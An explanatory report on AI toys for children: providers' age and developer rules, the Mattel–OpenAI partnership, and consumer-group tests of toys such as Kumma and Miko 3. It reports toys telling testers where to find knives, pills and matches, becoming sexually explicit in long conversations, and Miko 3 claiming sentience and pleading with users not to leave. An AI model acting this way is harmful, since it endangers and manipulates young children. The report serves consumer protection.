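# AI companies' age rules and the use of their models in children's toys

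## Chatbot age limits and Mattel's partnership with OpenAI, from June 2025

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI make large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and set minimum ages of 13 or 18 for their own chatbots. They also sell access to these models to other businesses, including some that use them in talking toys for children as young as three.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tests toys and publishes the results. Fairplay, an American nonprofit that campaigns against marketing to children, advises parents not to buy any AI toys.

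### How an AI toy answers a question

An AI toy holds open-ended conversations by sending a child's speech over the internet to a language model. Talking dolls existed long before AI toys, but people wrote their lines. Melodi Dinçer of the Tech Justice Law Project (2025) pictured marketing executives in a room arguing over what a pull-string doll would say. An AI toy's model composes each reply when the child asks, so the toymaker cannot read the replies in advance and can only try to steer them.

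Suppose a three-year-old asks a plush bear why the moon follows the car. The bear records the question and sends it over the home wifi to the toymaker's server. According to Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, some of these toys listen all the time, and all of them collect data on children. The child has not agreed to any of this and is too young to do so. A parent has usually accepted the toymaker's terms, typically while setting up the toy through a phone app.

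On the server, voice-recognition software turns the recording into text. The toymaker's program then attaches the system prompt, a set of hidden standing instructions to the model, such as to speak as a friendly bear to a small child and to avoid certain subjects. The system prompt and any filters the toymaker adds are the toy's guardrails. Parents accept the toymaker's terms without seeing any of this. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* includes a letter, signed by 67 organisations and 42 individuals, complaining that toymakers do not make clear which models they use, how they tested the toys or what guardrails they put in place.

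The server then sends the instructions and the child's question to the model provider, the company that runs the model. It does this through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets another firm's product send text or speech to a model and get replies. To use the API, the toymaker has opened a developer account and accepted the provider's developer terms. The model writes a reply, the API returns it to the toymaker's server, and speech software turns it into a voice that plays from the bear.

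Toys differ in how they divide this work between the toy, the server and outside firms, but the agreements usually follow the same pattern. The provider has an agreement with the toymaker, and the toymaker has one with the parent. A chatbot's minimum age would normally appear in an agreement between the provider and the household, but with a toy there need not be one.

### Consumer terms, developer terms and COPPA

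Consumer terms are the rules a person accepts when opening an account for a provider's own chatbot. According to a letter from two US senators, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not intended for children under 13, that it can produce inappropriate output, and that parents and educators should be cautious about exposing children to it. Even so, in a Pew Research survey cited in *Dangers posed by AI-powered toys* (Branch, 2025), one parent in ten said that their 5- to 12-year-old children used chatbots.

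Developer terms are addressed to the business that builds a product, and that business deals with the users. The provider receives only text and accompanying instructions, which may come from a bank, a hospital or a toy bear, so it is poorly placed to ask each user's age. It therefore makes rules for developers and relies on them to know their own customers. This is partly reasonable, because a developer can build something much narrower than a general chatbot, and a bear that only tells bedtime stories needs different rules from a program that will discuss anything. But OpenAI's warning concerns what the model can produce, and the model inside the bear is the same one. Protecting the child from unsuitable output depends on the toymaker's guardrails and whatever checking the provider does.

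A third document, OpenAI's usage policy, lists forbidden uses and binds both consumers and developers. *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025), a National Public Radio report, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila on the policy. Raila wrote that it forbids anyone to use OpenAI's services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old" and that it applies to every developer on the API. On its face, the policy does not forbid developers to have minors as users, so a toymaker could comply with it while selling toys for three-year-olds.

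In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also draws a line at 13. It requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from a child under that age, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it. The law is probably why 13 is such a common minimum age online, since a company that keeps younger children out has much less to do to comply. A company that sells toys for three-year-olds can't keep them out, so it needs a parent's permission before its product collects their data. PIRG's Teresa Murray told Veltman that this data may include a child's voice, name, date of birth, favourite toys and favourite friends. Because COPPA covers only privacy, a toymaker could get consent for every recording and still sell a bear that explains how to light a match.

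### The announcement and its critics

Most of the firms that first sold AI toys were small, but Mattel, which owns Barbie, Hot Wheels and Fisher-Price, is one of the largest toymakers in the world. On 12 June 2025, Mattel and OpenAI announced what they called a strategic collaboration. Mattel said it would use OpenAI's technology in products and experiences based on its brands, and promised "age-appropriate play experiences with an emphasis on innovation, privacy, and safety". It would also give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version of the chatbot, to help with product development. It expected to announce a first product before the end of the year. OpenAI's *Bringing the magic of AI to Mattel’s iconic brands* (2025) mentioned "careful consideration" but included little else on safety. Neither company's announcement gave an age range.

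Buckley (2025), in *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products*, reported a few more details from a joint interview with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Josh Silverman, Mattel's chief franchise officer. Talks had begun late in 2024. The technology might lead to digital assistants based on Mattel characters, or make games such as Uno and the Magic 8 Ball more interactive. Silverman declined to describe the first product, but said that Mattel was not licensing its characters to OpenAI and kept full control of whatever the two companies made. This matters for responsibility because Mattel would be the developer in the ordinary sense, with OpenAI as its supplier.

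Objections came within days. In Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel’s new partnership with OpenAI* (2025), executive director Josh Golin asked Mattel to end the partnership. He said the company had learned nothing from the failure of Hello Barbie, a talking doll it released in 2015, which he called a "creepy surveillance doll". Besides raising privacy concerns, he saw no reason to trust the companies' guardrails, because language models often state falsehoods or give harmful advice.

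Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, argued in the group's *Mattel’s Open AI Collaboration Is Dangerous for Children* that young children cannot fully tell reality from play, and that a toy that talks like a person may draw them away from other children and hurt their social development. Weissman wanted Mattel to rule out AI in children's toys.

Better engineering would partly address Golin's complaint about bad advice, but not Weissman's concern that a toy could harm a child by being too good a companion. A toy that never says anything unsuitable could even be worse, if the child loves it more as a result. Weissman did not measure this risk, and the senators who later wrote to the FTC acknowledged that little is known about how such toys affect children's learning and social development. This lack of evidence leaves both harm and safety unproven, which is awkward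 for a company proposing to sell the toys.

### The case for a large toymaker

There is a decent argument that parents should prefer Mattel to the firms already selling AI toys. Parents have known Mattel's brands for decades, and one transcript of a Barbie talking about sex would damage all of them, while an unknown seller of plush bears has much less to lose. A large company can also pay for testing and is more likely to be around in three years; some early AI toys stopped working when their makers went out of business. The Toy Association, which represents American toy manufacturers, similarly told Veltman that parents should buy only from reputable toymakers, brands and retailers. It added that responsible firms must meet more than 100 federal safety standards and tests, and it counted COPPA among them.

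The Association represents its members, and a count of standards is weak evidence about conversation, for which COPPA, at least, sets no standards. Hello Barbie also weakens the argument from reputation, since Mattel released the doll despite having a famous name to protect. Yet the argument gets some support from Fairplay's own claim that its campaign helped make the doll fail commercially. Public criticism can hurt a company that depends on parents' trust, and expecting that harm gives the company a motive to be careful.

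Others defend AI toys more broadly. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told California's legislators in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) that a ban would deny children potentially beneficial technology and discourage investment. The benefits are still only potential, but if such a toy can be made well, a company with Mattel's money and OpenAI's cooperation seems likelier than most to make it.

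### A first product for older users, then a delay

Mattel had meanwhile given its critics part of what they wanted, since its first product would not be for young children. Bangor University's *Mattel and OpenAI have partnered up* explained that OpenAI does not design its services for children under 13, so "in principle" Mattel would concentrate on families and older children. In November 2025, OpenAI also told Veltman that the initial products would not be for users under 13.

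That month PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that used an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual subjects and how to light matches, and OpenAI suspended the bear's maker. On 15 December 2025 Mattel confirmed that it would miss its deadline. "We don't have anything planned for the holiday season," a representative said, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The company described AI as a complement to traditional play and gave no new date. As context for the delay, Axios cited reports of chatbots feeding delusions and suicidal thoughts, and the troubles of other AI toys, but it did not quote Mattel giving a reason.

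In Fairplay's *Statement on Mattel delaying release of its first toy with OpenAI* (2025), Rachel Franz, who directs its programme for young children, explained the delay by saying that Mattel had "heard the concerns" of Fairplay's coalition. She urged the company to make the delay permanent. Franz may be right about the cause, but an unfinished product would also explain the delay.

According to the Axios report, Mattel said it chose an older audience because OpenAI's developer interface supports only users aged 13 and over. If so, it is unclear how OpenAI's models came to be in toys for small children. Kumma used one, and Veltman named the robot pet Loona as another toy that used OpenAI's technology. Raila attributed the suspension of Kumma's maker to the rule against exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors, and Raila's statement to Veltman did not mention a minimum age for a toy's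 users. Mattel may have read OpenAI's terms more strictly than OpenAI enforced them against smaller customers, or it may have had its own reasons to start with older buyers and found the terms a convenient explanation. PIRG examined the terms in March 2026.

The phrase "older customers and families" is also vague, because families can include small children. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator in California, raised this in a January 2026 letter to the chief executives of both companies (California State Senate, 2026). He asked whether the products would be for children under 13 and, if they were for families, whether that meant children and adults using them together. He also asked whether any of the products would act as a friend or companion, how the companies would test them, and whether regulators could see the first one before it went on sale. The answers matter because a six-year-old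 could still play an interactive Uno with their family even if the box were labeled 13 and over.

### The senators' letter to the Federal Trade Commission

Two days after the Axios report, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mattel and five other toymakers to ask what safeguards they had, according to *Blackburn & Blumenthal Press Toy Makers on AI-Powered Toys* (2025), published by Blackburn's office. On 12 March 2026, Democratic Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand approached the regulator instead.

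The senators' letter to the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, supported the Commission's earlier decision to open an inquiry into AI companion products under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to hand over information. The senators also asked the Commission to seek court orders against deceptive marketing of AI toys and to penalise breaches of COPPA. They wrote that a search for "AI toys" on Amazon gave more than 2,000 results, at prices from under $10 to $999. Sellers promised "academic tutoring", better critical thinking or "a safe, gentle friend", largely without evidence. On privacy, the senators relied on a PIRG audit, which had found toys that misdescribed their handling of data and failed to obtain consent.

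OpenAI's age warning was central to their case. They wrote that the company's GPT models "were never designed for children", and OpenAI itself said that ChatGPT was not for those under 13. They then listed what AI toys had told testers about knives, matches and sex, and said these results helped explain the warning. In parentheses, they wondered why OpenAI would then agree to work with Mattel.

The argument is stronger against OpenAI than against toymakers. OpenAI's warning is about ChatGPT, while an AI toy uses a model through the API, with a system prompt and filters that the toymaker can make stricter than ChatGPT's. A toymaker could fairly say that the warning is for a different product. That reply is weaker coming from OpenAI, because one of its reasons for the warning, that the model may produce inappropriate output, is about the model itself. The senators' complaint about marketing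 does not depend on the warning, since calling a toy bear a tutor without evidence is a problem on its own.

According to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Senator Duckworth's office, the two senators wanted an investigation into whether "Mattel and other toy companies" were marketing age-inappropriate toys deceptively. But their letter mentions Mattel only once, in a parenthesis about its partnership with OpenAI, which had apparently put nothing on sale. The letter's examples of bad behaviour all came from other companies' toys. The senators set the Commission no deadline, and the letter does not oblige it to open a case.

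### The partnership in December 2026

At the end of September 2026, before Mattel had shown a product from its partnership with OpenAI, its board named Roger Lynch chairman and chief executive, according to *Mattel Appoints Roger Lynch as Chairman, Chief Executive Officer* (Battle, 2026). Ynon Kreiz, who ran the company when it signed with OpenAI, left for Paramount, according to *It's Official* (Zahn, 2026). Kreiz had suggested in an interview that Mattel was not planning an AI Barbie, and Padilla had asked for confirmation, but the decision is now Lynch's.

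The company Lynch took over was growing without AI toys. In November, Zahn (2026) reported in *Mattel Q3 Sales Climb as Hot Wheels, KPop Demon Hunters Deliver* that third-quarter sales had risen 4% to $1.81 billion, with Hot Wheels, games and dolls all up. But billings for infant, toddler and preschool toys fell 16% to $221 million. A talking toy for small children would belong in that category, which OpenAI's age limit, as Mattel described it, excludes from the partnership. As of early December 2026, a year after the missed deadline, the two companies appear neither to have released a product together nor to have ended the partnership.

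## The Kumma bear, OpenAI's suspension of its maker and Fairplay's advisory, November 2025 to January 2026

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund reports on dangerous toys every year before Christmas, usually on choking hazards, lead and magnets. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) also bought four AI toys and talked to them for the fortieth edition, *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published on 13 November.

### What PIRG asked the toys

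Each toy cost less than $200. Curio's Grok is a plush rocket for ages 3 to 12 and is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of the same name. Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels with a screen for a face, for ages 5 to 10. Kumma is a teddy bear from FoloToy, a Singapore company that gave no age range for it. The fourth toy, Robot MINI, could not keep an internet connection long enough to test, so the results cover only the other three.

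It was hard to tell which models the toys used. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o unless its owner picked another model on FoloToy's website. Curio mentioned OpenAI and Perplexity AI only in its privacy policy, in a list of firms that might receive a child's data. Miko 3's packaging and product page named no model.

The researchers asked the toys where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs, violence and religion. They did this at the start of a conversation and again during longer conversations of ten minutes to an hour. If a toy had an age setting, they set it to five. They also told each toy that they had to leave, and checked what it recorded and what parents could control.

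| | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 (Miko) | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous objects it helped to find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
| Adult subjects in long conversations | Kept to its limits | Forgot most of what came before | Became sexually explicit |
| When the tester wanted to leave | Sometimes suggested another game | Sometimes objected or played a music video | Said goodbye and offered to talk again |
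| Microphone | Always on | Waits for a wake word | Works while the child presses a button |
| What parents can see | Full transcripts | A summary of use | Nothing |

In short conversations, all three toys mostly avoided adult subjects, though Kumma tended to give a little information before moving on. In longer ones, including one that started with a children's cartoon, Kumma described sexual practices in detail and introduced some that the researcher had not mentioned.

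OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Part of the reason may be that a model usually receives the earlier conversation along with each new message, so the toymaker's instructions make up a shrinking share of its input. Miko 3 fits this explanation, because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next. This made it a dull companion but left little chance for a conversation to drift. However, Grok stayed within its limits even in long conversations, so a toymaker can apparently do better than FoloToy did.

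Kumma gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running a model from Mistral, a French company. OpenAI was therefore not responsible for everything the bear said, and losing access to OpenAI's models would not by itself have stopped FoloToy from using another company's.

Kumma had the worst conversations of the toys tested but the best protection against unintended recording, because it recorded only while someone pressed its paw. Grok listened whenever it was on and several times joined in the researchers' own conversations. Miko 3's app misled parents about how much the robot was used, reporting 19 minutes in a week when the researchers had used it for over an hour. Miko also charged for time limits that did not apply to the robot itself.

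### How much the tests can show

No children took part in the tests. The adult testers sometimes pressed a subject persistently, and Murray and colleagues accept that a child is unlikely to ask about sex in the way they did. They consulted experts in developmental psychology about the method. However, they tested only three toys, and the same toy could answer the same question differently on another day. The tests show what these toys could say to a child, but not how often a child would hear it.

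Physical toy tests work in much the same way, so that is less of a weakness than it may seem. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission checks whether small parts fit inside a cylinder of fixed size, without needing evidence that a child has choked. But the cylinder gives every tester the same result, and there is no agreed measure of how far to press a talking toy before holding its maker responsible. The questions about knives and matches are therefore more persuasive than the sexual conversations, because a five-year-old could easily ask where the knives are, and Kumma answered without being pressed.

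### The suspension and the bear's return

Before publication, OpenAI told PIRG that its policies require developers to keep minors safe, that it offers them tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitors its services for violations. It also confirmed that no one under 13 may use any of its models. A toy for three-year-olds using one would therefore break that rule regardless of what the toy said.

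OpenAI suspended FoloToy soon after the report came out. According to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025), PIRG said on 14 November that OpenAI had told it of the suspension. OpenAI cited its rule against exploiting minors, not its age limit. A developer suspended over what its toy says can fix the toy and ask to be reinstated, but no fix would make a toy for small children comply with a ban on users under 13. Such a ban would also affect other toymakers. On 20 November Fairplay still listed Curio and Loona's maker as users of OpenAI's technology.

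OpenAI told PIRG that it watched for violations, yet it suspended FoloToy only after a consumer group had published transcripts. Offering safety tools also does little if a toymaker can decline them. In *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations*, Landymore reported for the technology site Futurism that FoloToy had told PIRG it did not use OpenAI's filters and had built its own moderation system.

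FoloToy withdrew all its products from sale. It later said it had carried out an internal audit, strengthened its content moderation and sent new safety rules to its toys through its cloud system, and that it was gradually resuming sales. On 28 November, about two weeks after the episode began, the news agency AFP found Kumma on sale again, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Two weeks may have been enough to fix the bear, because a toymaker can rewrite a system prompt on its server and change every bear at once, without a recall. PIRG's researchers said the returned bear behaved better, according to a copy of a report from The Verge on the site techyes. But FoloToy had audited itself, and a toymaker can also make a toy worse overnight, for instance by switching to a cheaper model, while the bear looks the same to a parent.

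Journalists disagreed about which model Kumma was using by then. Gizmodo noticed the phrase "powered by GPT-4o" on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Futurism asked both companies and got no reply. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, wrote that OpenAI was "seemingly" letting FoloToy back, and in December he described the bear as running on GPT-5 models. FoloToy later claimed to use an OpenAI model. If OpenAI did restore access, it accepted FoloToy's fixes within two weeks, and parents had no way to learn why.

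### The Alilo bunny

In December 2025 PIRG published a second round of tests, which added the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Alilo sold the toy on Amazon for $84.99, marketed it for children aged three and up, and said it ran on a smaller version of GPT-4o. Landymore reported that the bunny began discussing sexual subjects after about twenty minutes, compared with ten for Kumma, and then introduced new ones unprompted. As with Kumma, the conversation had begun with children's films and television.

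If Alilo correctly described the model in its bunny, OpenAI's usage policies already applied when the toy went on sale but weren't enough to keep an unsuitable product off the market. The bunny failed PIRG's tests again in November 2026, despite the publicity, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

Other testers got similar results. NBC News' *AI kids' toys talk about sex and issue Chinese Communist Party talking points* describes the broadcaster's test of five toys, including the bunny, Miko 3, Curio's Grok and a talking sunflower from FoloToy. Several gave tips about dangerous household items. NBC's testers were also adults asking leading questions, but their results did not depend on PIRG's wording.

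PIRG's December tests also looked more closely at emotional attachment to the toys. Miko 3 told researchers that it was alive and sentient, and it shivered as if dismayed when they wanted to leave. Filters for sex or knives would not catch this behavior, because asking a child to stay is not indecent.

### Fairplay's five reasons

Three weeks earlier, on 20 November, Fairplay had advised families not to buy AI toys that season. Its *AI Toys are NOT Safe for Kids* (2025) gave five reasons, and attachment was central to its warning too.

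Fairplay first said that the toys usually ran on the same AI models that had already harmed children through chatbots, and it cited PIRG's tests as evidence that the danger carried over into toys. PIRG's results were more mixed. The toys Kumma and Grok both appeared to rely on OpenAI's models, but Kumma failed badly while Grok's guardrails mostly held, so safety depends on the toymaker's guardrails as well as the model.

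Fairplay's next concern was trust. Like Weissman, it argued that young children can't reliably tell what is real, and it cited a finding that 75% of children aged 3 to 10 believed Amazon's Alexa always told the truth. The finding dates from 2017 and concerns a household speaker, but it does show that small children will believe a machine with a voice. An AI toy also has a face and claims to be the child's best friend.

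Fairplay has the least direct evidence for its claim that AI toys disrupt relationships and resilience. It argues that a toy designed to please avoids the conflicts that teach children to get on with people. It concedes that no one yet knows what happens when a child learns about friendship from such a toy, but infers from other research on child development that the damage could be severe.

Fairplay's privacy claims were better supported, because much of the evidence comes from the toys' features and the companies' own policies. Some toys have cameras and facial recognition as well as microphones. Fairplay pointed out that a toy may record a visiting friend whose parents never agreed to it. PIRG added the example of Kumma, which started talking, and so collecting a child's speech, before anyone had asked for a parent's consent.

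Finally, Fairplay argued that AI toys take time from better play. A child with an ordinary teddy bear has to invent both sides of the conversation, and Fairplay holds that this pretending helps children learn to solve problems and manage their feelings. An AI toy supplies the bear's side and prompts the child to keep talking. Fairplay's argument seems plausible for a child who spends hours with the toy, but much less so for one who forgets about it after a week.

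About 80 experts and 80 organisations endorsed the advisory, according to Fairplay's *AI Toys Unsafe for Kids this Holiday Season, Advisory Warns* (2025). They included Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who has written about people's attachment to machines; Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who studies children's use of media; and Michelle Ponti, who chairs the Canadian Paediatric Society's digital health task force. The individual signatories also included a cloud computing engineer and a biotechnologist, so the specialists' endorsements are more significant than the total number.

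### Fix the toys or refuse them

Murray and colleagues advised parents to find out which model an AI toy uses, prefer a toy with a button for recording, and test the toy for at least an hour before giving it to a child. They also suggested that children use it in shared rooms. PIRG did not tell parents to refuse AI toys, but Murray and colleagues warned that a toy could pass all these checks and still be harmful. They wanted toymakers to disclose their models and safeguards, and they objected to selling toys as "best friends".

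"There is nothing that will make chatbot products safe for children," Turkle said in Fairplay's release. Testing, disclosure and better filters can reduce bad answers, but they do not address the worry, also raised in objections to Mattel's plans, about a child having a machine for a friend. PIRG shared that worry but treated it as an open question.

The two groups also differed on benefits. Fairplay called the educational value of AI toys "minimal" and said companies claimed it without research. PIRG cited a study in which a chatbot improved primary-school pupils' results in English as a foreign language, and thought such programs might one day supplement teachers and parents, as The National (2025) also reported. A University of Cambridge study of March 2026 likewise found possible language benefits. Fairplay's dismissal is therefore too broad if applied to children's use of chatbots in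 general, but more defensible for the toys then on sale. A classroom program with a teacher nearby is very different from a toy bear in a child's bedroom, and PIRG noted that researchers wanted specialised systems for teaching.

### Common Sense Media's assessment

In January 2026 Common Sense Media published an assessment of three toys, Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. It found that 27% of the toys' outputs were not appropriate for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. Common Sense Media had set the test accounts to ages 6 to 13, and all three toys had guardrails on sensitive subjects.

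The figure supports Fairplay's warning about content and shows that the problem went beyond Kumma. The share depends on what the testers asked and what they counted as inappropriate, and a tester looking for failures will find more of them than a child asking about dinosaurs, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of what a child hears from an AI toy is unsuitable. The test accounts also gave the ages of schoolchildren, so the figure doesn't directly measure what the toys would say to three-year-olds.

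Even so, Common Sense Media advised against AI toys for children five and under, and urged extreme caution for those from 6 to 12. The rule for small children has to rest mainly on what is known about their development, as Fairplay's does. Common Sense Media's advice is a sensible compromise for parents who find Fairplay's too sweeping, because it is strictest for the children least able to understand what the toy is.

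The assessment also bears on Fairplay's suspicion that companies would profit from children's attachment. Some toys presented themselves as always-available companions but limited free use to 30 hours a month, so a child who had grown fond of one could keep using it beyond that only if someone paid. In a poll published with the assessment, more than half of parents did not want an AI toy to act as a friend or give comfort, while nearly one in five did.

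### What the toymakers answered

The Toy Association again pointed to mandatory standards and tests in its reply to PIRG, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI toys found making disturbing comments to kids, report warns*. In PIRG's account, those tests cover hazards such as sharp edges, batteries, magnets and lead, which are unrelated to what a toy says.

Curio told Veltman that it had "meticulously designed" its guardrails to protect children, and encouraged parents to monitor conversations through its app. PIRG's results partly support this, since Grok refused most of the dangerous questions and the transcripts were reasonably accurate. But Curio expects parents to read their child's conversations, and a parent who reads the answer about plastic bags later can't prevent the child from hearing it.

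Ritvik Sharma, a senior vice president at Miko, told Veltman that facial recognition on the company's robot was optional, that the robot processed all images itself without sending them anywhere, and that a shutter could cover the camera lens. PIRG had found a privacy policy that allowed Miko to store biometric data for up to three years. Both could be true if the data stays on the robot, though a parent reading the policy would be unlikely to realize this. Sharma's answer did not address the robot's pleas for users to stay. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that Senator Marsha Blackburn later took a Miko to a hearing and objected to lines such as "please don't go!"

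In December 2025, Blackburn and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent their letter to Mattel, Miko, Curio, FoloToy, Little Learners (which sold Robot MINI) and Keyi Robot (which makes Loona). In January 2026, experts and organisations asked the same companies to make their answers to the senators public, in a letter published by Fairplay (2026) that complained of secrecy about models and guardrails. Mattel had little to disclose because it had delayed its first product with OpenAI. Parents could at least have learned from a public answer which company's model Miko 3 used to talk to their child.

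## PIRG's study of the AI companies' rules and sign-up checks, March 2026

On 2 March 2026 PIRG published *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*, by R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich, who had also written its December report on AI toys. Cross and Erlich compared what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta require of chatbot users with what the companies require of developers. They also opened developer accounts to see what the companies would ask, and searched online for toys that sellers claimed used the companies' models.

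### Rules for users and rules for developers

All five companies set a minimum age for their own chatbots, but their rules for developers vary much more. In the table, OpenAI's conditions come from its usage policy and its Services Agreement of 1 May 2025, which is its contract with businesses and developers. The other companies' rules are those that *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* (Landymore) and *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (NBC News, 2026) reported at the time of PIRG's study.

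| Provider | Minimum age for its own chatbot | May developers build for minors? | Conditions | Did sign-up ask about minors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Yes | Parental consent; no exploiting, endangering or sexualising minors | No |
| Google | 13 | No, if under-18s are the audience or likely users | Does not apply | No |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Age-appropriate guardrails; telling users that the product is AI; extra terms for organisations | Yes |
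| xAI | 13 | Business terms lack the consumer age limit | No age-related condition reported | No |
| Meta | 13 | No rule reported | No condition reported | No |

Google has the strictest rule. According to a copy of the NBC article on the site NBC News Clone, Google bars organisations from using its products in any service aimed at under-18s or "likely to be accessed by" them. The second condition is broad enough to exclude a family quiz game, and both conditions cover a talking bear for three-year-olds. Google's problem is enforcing the rule, which already forbids the toys.

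Anthropic has the highest age limit for its own chatbot but lets developers build products for children. Its spokesperson told NBC that it requires its own users to be adults because young people run a higher risk of bad experiences with chatbots. Developers who serve minors must add suitable guardrails and tell users that they are dealing with AI. That notice may help a parent but will mean little to a three-year-old with a talking bear. Organisations must also accept supplementary terms on products for minors, but NBC's reporters found that these terms never appeared if a developer registered as an "individual". The general usage policy still applies to individuals, but a person building a toy alone could miss the rules specific to children's products.

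xAI sets an age limit in its consumer terms but not in its terms for business customers. The omission does not exempt a toymaker from COPPA, but the toymaker would find no similar rule in its contract to alert it that use by small children is a problem.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. In November 2025 it told PIRG that no one under 13 may use any of its models. But Landymore reported in March that OpenAI still allowed several makers of children's toys to use them, and that it had made those companies responsible for keeping minors safe and away from unsuitable content.

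### Children's data in OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI's older business terms, from November 2023, came close to ruling out AI toys for small children, though they didn't mention toys. OpenAI (2023) forbade developers to send it "any personal information of children under 13". The same clause, which also appears in an undated copy of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, required a parent's consent before any minor used the services.

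A voice toy could hardly have complied. If the toymaker turns speech into text on its own server, it can keep the recording and send only the text. But a four-year-old will tell a toy bear her name, her brother's name and where she goes to nursery. Software can remove some of these details before the text leaves the server, but it will miss others. A toy that sends sound directly to a speech model sends personal information whenever a child speaks, because COPPA counts a recording of a child's voice as personal information.

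The Services Agreement is looser. In it, OpenAI forbids customers to let minors use its services without consent from a parent or guardian, but no longer includes the ban on young children's data in the list of restrictions. This appears to be the contract in force, because OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page lists it as the agreement for businesses and developers, and OpenAI's *Service Terms* refer to it. OpenAI keeps the older ban in its terms for apps offered through its own services.

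So the main contract does not itself stop a toymaker from sending OpenAI a three-year-old's words if a parent has agreed. But it requires customers to follow the law and OpenAI's other policies, which could contain a stricter rule. Mattel still spoke of a minimum age of 13 for the developer interface in December 2025, seven months after the date on the agreement. That same month, however, Harding (2025), in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reported that OpenAI requires developers of children's products to comply with COPPA and obtain parental consent. COPPA covers only children under 13, so the requirement would be pointless if none of them could use the product.

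A toymaker could reasonably conclude from the contract alone that it may sell to small children with their parents' permission, but would conclude from OpenAI's answer to PIRG that it may not.

### Opening an account and building a bear

When PIRG signed up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", Landymore reported. They asked for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors.

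PIRG then used the platforms of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to build a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear, taking less than 15 minutes on each. In *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa adds that the group had registered as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." If so, most of the companies asked no further questions of a customer with "toy" in its name. The article also repeats dubious claims about radiation from wifi toys, so the detail about the name needs better support.

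The experiment tested only the first check a developer meets. No child used PIRG's bear, and Anthropic's rules would have allowed a real toy with proper safeguards. A provider might also prefer to let developers experiment freely and examine their accounts once they have real customers. According to NBC News, most leading AI companies monitor the requests they receive and can ban customers who break their rules. But Kumma and the Alilo bunny had reached buyers under that system.

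Cross told Landymore that she was surprised by how little information the companies collected. She said that in their place, she would at least keep a list of the customers who had told her they were building for children. A provider with such a list could send those developers its rules for minors, or check their accounts more often, without turning anyone away.

### Toys that advertise a famous model

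PIRG found more than 20 toys online whose sellers claimed to use OpenAI's models and five whose sellers claimed to use Google's. Sellers of other toys claimed to use models from Anthropic or xAI, at least in part. If the five Google claims are true, those toys appear to break Google's terms. Da Costa says BubblePal and Miko's robots use Google's Gemini models but does not explain how anyone confirmed this.

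Nobody has verified most of these claims, and some look false. Some sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products, which a real customer would be less likely to do. NBC News also treated claims to use both OpenAI and Google as suspicious. That is weaker evidence, because a toymaker can connect its server to several providers, and Kumma's owners could choose among models. Sellers have a reason to falsely claim they use ChatGPT, because parents have heard of it and may take it as a sign of quality.

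OpenAI's Services Agreement makes the claims even harder to interpret. It bars each side from using the other's name in marketing, or speaking publicly about their relationship, without written permission. A toymaker that follows the agreement may therefore keep quiet about which model it uses, while one without a contract can print OpenAI's name on the box. The clause also hinders the disclosure PIRG and Fairplay want from toymakers, although OpenAI could solve this by giving permission.

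PIRG's count is best read as a count of advertisements. It could overstate the number of toys that use the companies' models, because some sellers lie, or understate it, because others don't mention their model. Even a false advertisement is evidence of poor oversight by the providers, though, because OpenAI and Google could search for their names as PIRG did and find it.

### FoloToy and GPT-5.1

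FoloToy, whose access OpenAI had suspended over Kumma, still claimed in March 2026 to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. If that is right, Landymore and Gizmodo were probably wrong to infer in November 2025 that OpenAI had restored it.

The simplest explanation is that FoloToy was advertising a model it did not use. It could also have opened a new account under another name, which, judging by PIRG's experience, would have taken a few minutes. Landymore raised the possibility that the company was running one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without an account. The advertisement would still have been false in that case, because GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model. FoloToy might even have used another customer's account. The Services Agreement forbids customers to resell access or trade API keys, the codes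 that identify an account, but a firm willing to evade a ban might also ignore that rule.

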